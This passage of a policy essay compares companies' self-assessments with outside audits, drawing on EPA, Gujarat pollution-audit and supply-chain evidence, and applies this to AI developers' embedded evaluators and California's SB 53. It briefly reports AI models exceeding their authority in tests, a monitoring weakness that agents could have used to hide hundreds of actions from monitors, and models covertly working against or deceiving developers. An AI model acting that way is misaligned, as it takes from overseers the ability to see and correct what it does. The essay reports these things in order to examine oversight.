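| 110 security requirements, LOGZONE | 110 | −170 | 280 points on the scale | Yes |
| 110 security requirements, MORSECORP | 104 | −142 | 246 points on the scale | Yes |
| 110 security requirements, groups of contractors | 81% comply | 25% comply | 56 percentage points | No |
| Handwashing by food workers | 77% always wash after raw meat | Attempts on 32% of all required occasions | 45 percentage points | No |
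| Handwashing by hospital doctors | 73% | 9% | 64 percentage points | Yes |
| Clinical guidelines, 37 comparisons | Varies | Varies | Median of 27 percentage points | Yes, in most comparisons |

Doctors who estimate their own handwashing for a researcher have much less to gain from exaggerating than a contractor that wants Navy work. The large gap between the doctors' estimates and their measured handwashing therefore suggests that people can badly misjudge their own routine behavior.

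### Rewarding companies that report themselves

If organisations hide faults for fear of punishment, a government can offer lighter penalties to those that confess. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this in 1995 with its Audit Policy. Until then, a company that looked for pollution problems risked collecting evidence against itself. For example, the brewer Coors paid for a study of its Colorado plant and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. It told the state, which sought more than $1 million in fines for a violation that officials would not have found on their own. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes this case and the policy's terms.

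An EPA fine combines the money that the company saved by breaking the rule with a "gravity" part that punishes the violation. The EPA waives the whole gravity part if the company finds the violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent another. If the company meets the other conditions but found the violation in some other way, the EPA waives 75 per cent. These reductions do not apply to repeated violations or to those that caused or could cause serious harm.

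Suppose the standard fine for a violation is $100,000, of which $40,000 is money the company saved by not complying. If the company discloses the violation after a systematic audit, it pays only the $40,000. If it stays silent and has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, its expected penalty is $20,000, so a company that cared only about money would stay silent. If the violation is instead an unfiled form that saved the company almost nothing, nearly all of the fine is for the gravity of the violation, and a company that discloses pays almost nothing.

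Pfaff and colleagues compared violations that companies disclosed to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 1994 and 1999 with those the EPA found by its usual methods. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of the disclosed violations and 17 per cent of those the EPA found. The disclosed violations would also have attracted smaller fines before any reduction, which suggests that they were less serious. In one batch of 600 violations that the EPA publicised, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

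By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. The EPA cited these totals as proof of success, but nobody can tell from them whether companies had few serious violations, failed to find them, or found and quietly fixed them.

### Whether self-policing changed conduct

The policy could still have worked if the promise to keep auditing made companies more careful. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short tested this with facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, and their results changed somewhat as the work progressed. In their 2007 paper, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, they found that facilities that disclosed violations went on to have better compliance records, and that regulators scrutinised them less, especially if their past records were clean.

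A better record under fewer inspections may not mean better compliance, because inspectors cannot record violations at a plant they do not visit. They may also be more lenient towards a company that has confessed, a possibility raised in the 2007 draft. The next version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), used an outcome that depends less on inspectors: abnormal events, such as accidents, that release toxic pollution. It found that these events became less frequent on average at facilities that committed to police themselves. The improvement was clear among facilities with clean past records, but there was no evidence of improvement among those with poor records. The published article of the same title (Toffel and Short, 2011) reports improvements in both compliance and environmental performance and concludes that the lighter scrutiny seemed justified.

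Other evidence is less favourable. In a comparison of 178 chemical industry facilities, toxic emissions followed similar trends whether or not a facility had used the Audit Policy, and formal enforcement actions were the best predictor of reductions. This is compatible with the more favourable evidence because a plant may legally emit a great deal, so it can stop breaking rules or having accidents without lowering its total emissions much. Self-policing may help companies obey existing limits while giving them little reason to go further.

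Toffel and Short's results for plants with poor records are more awkward for supporters of self-policing. Regulators most want to change the conduct of these companies, and an agency that reduced inspections for every company that promised to police itself would do the most damage among them. According to the 2008 paper, the EPA largely avoided this mistake because inspectors did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of disclosers with poor records.

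### Inspections and the threat of enforcement

Researchers disagree about whether inspections encourage companies to disclose violations, which is a separate question from whether companies keep the promises they make when disclosing. Short and Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for attention. This fits the expected-penalty model, because a company that expects inspectors to find a problem gains more by disclosing it first.

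A 2006 study found that past inspections and enforcement actions did not make a company more likely to use the EPA's Audit Policy. The study compared 551 companies that used the policy in the 1999 and 2000 fiscal years with 551 chosen at random from the thousands that the EPA had caught breaking environmental law. Large companies were more likely to use the policy than small ones.

The choice of comparison group weakens this result. The EPA often catches companies by inspecting them, so the 551 companies it had caught had probably faced more inspections than an average company. Even if inspections encouraged the other 551 to disclose, the two groups might have been inspected about equally often. Stretesky and Gabriel (2005) also compared disclosers with companies that regulators had caught, but they looked at inspection levels across whole industries and regions, and found more disclosure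 where inspections were common. On balance, the evidence suggests that inspections have some effect, though the 2006 result is a reason not to assume a large one.

The main source on whether companies carry out their promises to police themselves is Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), which followed facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Companies were more likely to keep these promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, summarizes the practical advice that watching companies works better than warning them.

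The two papers together describe a trade-off for regulators. The EPA once told small steel mills in a letter that they had a "unique opportunity" to comply before inspections increased. Letters like this can produce more disclosures, but some companies may respond only to avoid trouble, and these are less likely to change how they work. Frequent inspection of the whole industry does not have this drawback. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can add to traditional enforcement but cannot replace it.

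### Industry programmes with and without outside checks

An industry association can also ask its members to regulate themselves. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US chemical industry's main association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution prevention and process safety. In its first decade, however, the programme had no outside checks and no meaningful penalties.

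Andrew King and Michael Lenox evaluated the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the pollution that chemical plants reported to the EPA between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their industry were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that a programme without sanctions attracts companies that want the reputation of membership without doing the work. Because each plant estimates its own emissions, the result would be skewed if members had become more honest than non-members about what they released, though only a large difference in honesty would reverse it.

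In two papers from 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that Responsible Care raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent but cut accidents by about two-thirds. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its staff, while neighbours suffer most of the harm from routine pollution. Members may therefore have followed the parts of the programme that protected them.

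Responsible Care's effect on pollution was not unusual. In a 2008 meta-analysis of voluntary environmental programmes, quoted by Toffel and Short, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides concluded that participants "do not improve their environmental performance over nonparticipants". In their own review of the research, Toffel and Short report that most studies found little connection between self-regulation and measurable improvement, but several found that programmes with outside monitoring or certification did improve compliance or performance.

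A company needs an outside audit to be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that certified US plants complied better with air pollution law. In Los Angeles, the Labor Department pressed clothing companies to monitor the workshops that sewed for them, and David Weil (2005) found fewer and less serious minimum-wage violations at monitored workshops. Neither result proves that the checks improved compliance, since companies that accept an audit may already be better run than those that avoid one.

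Toffel and Short use the economic theory of signals to explain the contrast. A promise helps outsiders tell good companies from bad ones only if a bad company would find it too expensive to make. Suppose that membership of a programme is worth $50,000 in goodwill. If joining costs a well-run company $20,000 and a careless one $80,000, because the careless company has more to fix, only the well-run company will join. If the organisers reduce the cost to almost nothing, both will join, and outsiders can no longer use membership to tell them apart. The EPA did roughly this with WasteWise, a waste-reduction programme that companies could join by filling in a short online form. In another programme, it offered members posters, flags and draft letters of congratulation for politicians to sign, whatever results the members achieved.

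### Why self-assessments err

Vague requirements leave the assessor to decide what counts as compliance. The contractors' 110 security requirements are far more precise than the White House accord, yet one requires companies to scan for vulnerabilities "periodically". A contractor that scans once a year can mark this as met, while an assessor who expects monthly scans would not. Even neutral readers disagree about vague promises, as Wang and colleagues found when they scored the 2023 commitments. Ambiguity alone would produce errors in both directions, but organisations usually have a reason to prefer the favourable reading, so the errors tend to make them look better.

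The people who carry out a self-assessment also depend on those they assess. An IT manager who lowers a contractor's score from 110 to 60 may lose the company a contract and anger the executives who set the manager's pay. The same pressure can stop a company from correcting a score it has learned is wrong, as MORSECORP's 11-month delay suggests. Southern school districts that signed assurances of desegregation in the 1960s were likewise judging themselves when their funding depended on the answer. An independent committee of directors is less exposed to this pressure than employees are, but it usually relies on reports that employees prepare.

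Honest ignorance is probably more common than contractors' lawsuits or public scandals suggest. The Australian doctors remembered washing their hands but forgot the many times they had not. In a large company, the person who fills in the form may know the written policy but not whether staff follow it. Many British employers had never calculated their pay gap before the law required it. Some ignorance is deliberate. Pfaff and colleagues describe a company that would rather not find out whether its smokestack filter is faulty, because the EPA could learn of it.

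Each cause needs a different remedy. Clearer criteria help when the assessor is honest but confused. When the assessor is under pressure, clearer criteria mainly make it easier to prove that an answer was false, and someone else has to do the checking. When nobody in the organisation knows the answer, a penalty for wrong answers may encourage it to find out, as long as the penalty does not also punish companies for looking.

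### What only insiders can find

The strongest argument for self-assessment is that outsiders miss a great deal. Pfaff and colleagues cite Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points at four Texas plants for leaks and analyse four to seven million pieces of data. No agency could do this at every plant in the country. An inspector who visits for a day sees a small and possibly unrepresentative part of a company's work, and may not know enough about the technology to ask the right questions.

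AI developers have at least as large an advantage over outside testers. OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra tended to exceed its authority, and they did so before any customer had used the model. Developers can also test a model repeatedly during training, while outside testers often have only a short time with a finished version. Replacing these internal checks with an occasional outside audit would probably make the models less safe.

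Finding a problem is only useful to others if the company acts on it or tells someone who can. The Audit Policy's record suggests that companies report willingly when doing so does them little harm. American aviation has gone further to limit that harm. Pilots and other staff can report incidents to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Even this well-regarded programme lacks firm proof of its effect. The 2007 draft by Toffel and Short quotes GAO's finding that the two agencies had no formal national evaluation of it.

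Self-assessment also works better when outsiders can check some of the results. The Pentagon, for instance, could assess a random 1 per cent of contractors and compare the results with the contractors' own scores. The sample should be random because checking only companies already under suspicion would exaggerate the average error. If the contractors it checked had overstated their scores by 40 points on average, officials could suspect similar overstatement in the rest. Every contractor would also know that someone might check its answers. Both sides would need to apply the same written standard in the same way, and the assessors would need access to the evidence behind each score.

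### Why the gaps do not give a discount for AI companies

The evidence does not indicate which of these figures, if any, should be used to correct what AI companies say about themselves, and the corrections differ widely. A future survey might find that AI companies claim to keep 80 per cent of their commitments. If their claims were as inflated as those of the defence contractors, the true rate would be about 25 per cent. Subtracting the clinicians' median overestimate of 27 points would give 53 per cent, and using the Australian doctors' ratio would give about 10 per cent.

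The gap between self-assessed and measured compliance depends on the requirement, the reward for a good score and the chance of being caught. A contractor faces 110 fixed requirements and could lose business if it admits to missing them. An AI company writes many of its own requirements, so it can keep failures out of its compliance score by promising less. It may also have more to fear from a false claim than a small contractor does, because journalists and rival companies follow it closely, and that would make its claims more accurate.

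There is often no outside measurement to compare with, either. Government assessors and contractors use the same list of requirements, but every AI developer has its own thresholds and tests. Two competent evaluators could therefore disagree about whether a model is dangerous without either misreporting anything. Self-assessments usually err in the company's favor, but an AI developer's may instead overstate the danger. When Anthropic could not rule out in 2025 that its models had reached a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards, so an outsider might have judged the danger to be lower than the company did.

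Finally, there are too few AI developers for an average to be much use in judging any one of them. Six companies signed the White House accord, and one false report would change the group's figures more than hundreds of careless contractors change the Pentagon's. The Pentagon's confidence labels are easier to apply to AI developers than its figures are. Under its rules, if a company's own board found that the company had complied with the accord, the finding would be a self-generated score, with a confidence level of "Low" until someone outside the company had checked the evidence.

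## Outside auditors and who pays them

An outside auditor has less reason than the company's own staff to overlook a problem, unless the company picks and pays the auditor. Pollution audits in Gujarat, India, are the best test of how much this matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) changed how some auditors were assigned and paid, then compared their reports with independent measurements.

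### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual arrangement, the plant chose and paid the auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

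These safeguards did little. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator distrusted the reports and barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the usual arrangement and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which made four changes:

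1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings (back-checks).
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

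Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that were under the usual arrangement, without telling auditors in advance. The table compares the two groups.

| Measure | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Smoke particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
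| Smoke particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. An auditor inventing a reading would choose this range to show compliance without attracting attention. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for smoke particles, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. The new arrangement greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it.

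In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when working under the new arrangement. The difference therefore did not arise simply because honest auditors moved to the new arrangement.

Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped.

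The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many remained above the limits. The regulator's penalties explain why the dirtiest plants cut the most. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit. In the expected-penalty model, better audits made punishment more likely, but the punishment still came from the regulator. Accurate audits would probably have had much less effect if the regulator had lacked the power to act on them.

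Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, because auditors under the new arrangement reported sharply higher pollution as soon as this pay began. But the researchers did not randomise when it began, so something else that changed that season may explain the increase.

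The changes also probably depended on one another. A reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win business when plants choose their auditors, even if someone checks a fifth of the readings. Without those checks, an auditor can collect a higher fee and still invent the readings. Copying only one part of the reform, such as payment from a central pool, might therefore achieve little.

The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. Their study covered only two years, and plants might eventually have learned to bribe the colleges that did the back-checks.

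### Audits of suppliers' factories

Evidence from supply chains points the same way, though it is not experimental. Large brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check wages, working hours and safety against a code of conduct. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors recorded fewer violations in the following circumstances:

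- An auditor on the team had audited the factory before.
- The team had less training or experience.
- The factory, rather than its customer, paid for the audit.
- All the auditors were men.

Nobody repeated these audits, so the true number of violations is unknown. A factory that gets the same auditor twice may have fixed the problems found the first time, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may run better factories. Still, the Gujarat back-checks make the result on payment easier to believe, because they showed that auditors hired by the plant were hiding violations. The results on training and experience suggest that independence alone isn't enough, since an honest auditor can also miss violations.

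*Auditor Independence and Outsourcing*, by Ashley Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel, distinguishes two ways an audit can fail: the auditor can "shill", reporting what the client wants to hear, or "shirk", doing too little work to find the violations. Who employs the auditor affects both. A brand's own staff don't need a factory's goodwill to keep their jobs, while an outside firm that earns a fixed fee per visit may gain by hurrying. Random assignment of auditors in Gujarat mainly addressed shilling, and back-checks also made shirking risky.

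### Two proposals for AI

AI companies could use outside auditors to check whether they follow their safety frameworks or whether those frameworks would control the risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) calls the first a compliance review and the second an adequacy review, and concentrates on compliance reviews. If a company promised in its framework to test a model every six months, a compliance reviewer would look for the dated test results, and an adequacy reviewer would ask whether six months was too long.

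By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commission compliance reviews. A company that commissions a review normally chooses the reviewer and pays the bill, as the Gujarat plants did. The company also wrote the criteria, because the reviewer checks whether it followed its own framework. The paper leaves access, publication and the consequences of a bad result to be decided for each review, and gives options from minimal to comprehensive. The main drawbacks of reviews, according to the paper, are leaks of confidential information, cost and damage to the company's reputation.

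*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal led by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, is broader. Its auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its practices against outside standards. The proposal describes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. The levels would let readers distinguish a brief audit from a thorough one, even if both were called "independent audits".

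That definition of an audit does not settle who should hire or pay the auditor, and it gives the auditor no power to stop a release. Some contributors have a stake in outside auditing because they work for organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports such access, arguing that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking this kind of work at the time, but the break-in happened during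 internal testing, which supports its argument.

Anthropic has gone further in keeping its promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, on 15 October the company announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material.

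This is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

1. Evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
3. Evaluators have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Its terms are much weaker than METR's, so the term "independent evaluators" could cover very different arrangements with Anthropic.

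Anthropic chose all of these evaluators but does not pay all of them. METR says it accepts no compensation for its assessments, although companies have given it free access to their models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund work by Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

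They object because the evaluation fee may be a small part of what an auditor earns from a developer. Suppose a consultancy earns $3 million a year for evaluating a developer and $50 million from other work with it. Paying the $3 million from a central pool would barely change the consultancy's incentives, because a harsh report could still cost it the other $50 million.

METR depends on AI companies for invitations to review their work, though not for fees. So far this has not kept it from publishing criticism. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noted that its own research had found answers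 to such surveys unreliable.

That review was useful because METR publicly disagreed with the company that had given it access. But METR could not check all the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the risk report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, and that METR had seen only some of this evidence, through other collaborations. METR also did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence out of the report.

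### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI began with a small trial from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in which the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site, and they worked on devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not say what it had removed.

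The two researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the ones that affect its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published. The trial shows that outsiders can take only a few weeks to find problems that a developer's own staff have missed, and that the public may have to rely on the developer's word about whether the problems were fixed.

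On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. The table draws on their announcements, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes OpenAI's terms at length.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
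| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful results | METR sets its priorities within that run; narrower than it had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks on site; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |

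OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed different terms with each. In many cases it also approves the individual members of their teams, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Apollo Research has the most clearly defined right to publish. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency".

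Interviews are harder to use because Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, but readers would not know whether the missing evidence was serious.

These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones and thezvi both point out that the evaluators do not have employee-like access, and thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In the 2025 proposal's terms, OpenAI has commissioned studies of its models and tests but not a compliance review. OpenAI presents the work as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The accord does not specify what access an auditor must have, so the pilots can satisfy it and still break Altman's promise.

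Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. The company sells tools for analysing the inside of AI models, and its main task is to help OpenAI find and fix problems during training. This may well make the models safer, but a firm that helps build a safeguard is poorly placed to judge it independently later. The arrangement looks much like contract work to thezvi.

Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken rules on sensitive company information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an evaluator will learn less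 from interviews if staff think they could be fired for speaking candidly.

### Too few auditors

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell's firm has a commercial interest in demand for outside security work, but his point about staffing is hard to dismiss. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, whereas METR's six staff have to read internal reports from a whole company while designing their own tests.

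Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face break-in spent a total of six days at OpenAI. There was too much material for them to review themselves, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Random sampling is a partial answer. Suppose a developer has 1,000 internal incident reports, 40 of which reveal a serious problem. If evaluators read 100 chosen at random, they will find about four of the 40, and the chance that they miss all of them is under 2 per cent. But if only one report reveals a serious problem, they have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. It is therefore easier for a small team to estimate how common serious problems are than to rule out a rare one. Sampling also requires a complete list of reports, which only the developer can provide.

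More auditors would need more money, and it is unclear where that would come from. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model". Donations may support too few evaluators, while relying on fees from developers would put evaluators under the same pressure as the auditors in Gujarat.

### Secrecy and standards

Developers worry that an evaluator could pass valuable secrets to a competitor. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in its negotiations. The worry is justified because the same fact can be both commercially sensitive and important to safety. For instance, a company's training method may explain both why its model outperforms rivals and why the model sometimes deceives users.

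The need for secrecy is a better reason to limit what evaluators publish than to limit what they see. Evaluators can work on company devices, as they did in OpenAI's trial, and publish a conclusion without the details behind it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) used a similar compromise. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each received a private report and could decide which confidential evidence became public, but METR says they had no editorial control. A company could still release only the evidence that flatters it, so the evaluator's right to object publicly to a redaction matters.

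A third objection is that auditors lack common standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could both meet the accord's audit commitment even if one's assessment was far less rigorous than the other's. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so her firm could gain from a rule that required accreditation. She also proposes measures that would constrain firms like hers, such as disclosing business ties before an assessment and submitting to independent quality review.

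Auditors can start before there is a common standard by checking whether a company has kept its own specific promises, as a compliance review does. They can keep vague frameworks from gaining an advantage by publishing the criteria next to the result and saying which important risks the framework leaves out.

### What a Gujarat-style reform would need

Developers could pay into a fund run by a body they do not control, which could assign evaluators and set their fees. The body could also have a second team repeat some of the first team's tests without warning. State law may eventually provide parts of this system, since Illinois has an audit requirement and California has a registry of auditors. The promises of September 2026 provide none of it, because each developer still selects its own evaluators.

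Random assignment would work less well for AI than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms could do the same job. Few organisations can test whether an AI model deceives its developers, and most of those have already worked with the companies they would audit. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, so a long relationship has some value. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. For example, a developer might have the same evaluator for three years but no say in who came next.

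Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder still. In Gujarat, a back-check measured the same pollutant at the same chimney, so its reading could be compared directly with the auditor's. Judgements about a model's dangers are less clear-cut, and a bonus for matching the back-check team could encourage both teams to report what they expect the other to find. Back-checks would suit narrower questions better, such as whether a monitoring system records every action or whether a company ran the tests it described.

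The Gujarat auditors could not close a plant, and none of the embedded evaluators appears to have the power to stop a training run or a release. An auditor may not need that power if someone else will act on the report. In Gujarat, the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, while under the White House accord, the report goes to a committee of the developer's own board.

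## Laws that attach penalties to AI companies' published frameworks

Under the White House accord, a company's board committee can legally ignore a critical audit. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that give outside officials some power over AI companies. The American laws mostly let each developer decide how much danger is acceptable. The developer writes its own frontier AI framework, but it must publish and follow it, and the state can punish a breach.

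Regulators take a similar approach in other fields where companies understand a hazard better than officials do. American meat plants, for example, write their own plans for controlling contamination, and federal inspectors hold them to those plans. Lawmakers then don't have to set technical limits that may be out of date within a year, but the law is only as strict as the document each company writes.

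### What California's SB 53 requires

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after technology companies objected. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026. An analysis for the California Assembly calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. SB 53 left out the third-party audits that SB 1047 had originally included. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener predicts that the audits could return under the next governor.

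*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the full text of the law, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers must also publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but they face no fine for failing to do so because the penalty clause mentions only large developers.

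A large developer's framework has to cover ten topics, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using a model inside the company. All ten concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion in property, in a single incident. The framework only has to describe the company's approach to each topic, so a company that never used outside evaluators could probably comply by stating that.

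The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore permit a change like Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge, as long as the company published its reasons.

A large developer must publish, on or before the day it deploys a new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. The Seoul commitments had no such deadline. Deploying means making the model available for others to use, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company might claim this exception for an "experimental" release like Google's in March 2025, but that would be hard to defend for a product open to every free user.

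SB 53 also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A company that skips a promised test and then claims to have run it risks two violations. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services:

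- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

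A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain these reports, but from 2027 the office must send the legislature an anonymised summary each year. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

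The penalty for a violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that whistleblowers are the only private parties who can sue, and only over their own treatment.

That protection is fairly strong for the people it covers. A dismissed employee, for example, has to show that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. But SB 53 covers only staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, and unlike the False Claims Act, it gives whistleblowers no share of the penalty. It protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues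 with the power to investigate, but not to outside evaluators. SB 53 might therefore not help the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, even if they were dismissed for their contact with evaluators.

### How other laws compare

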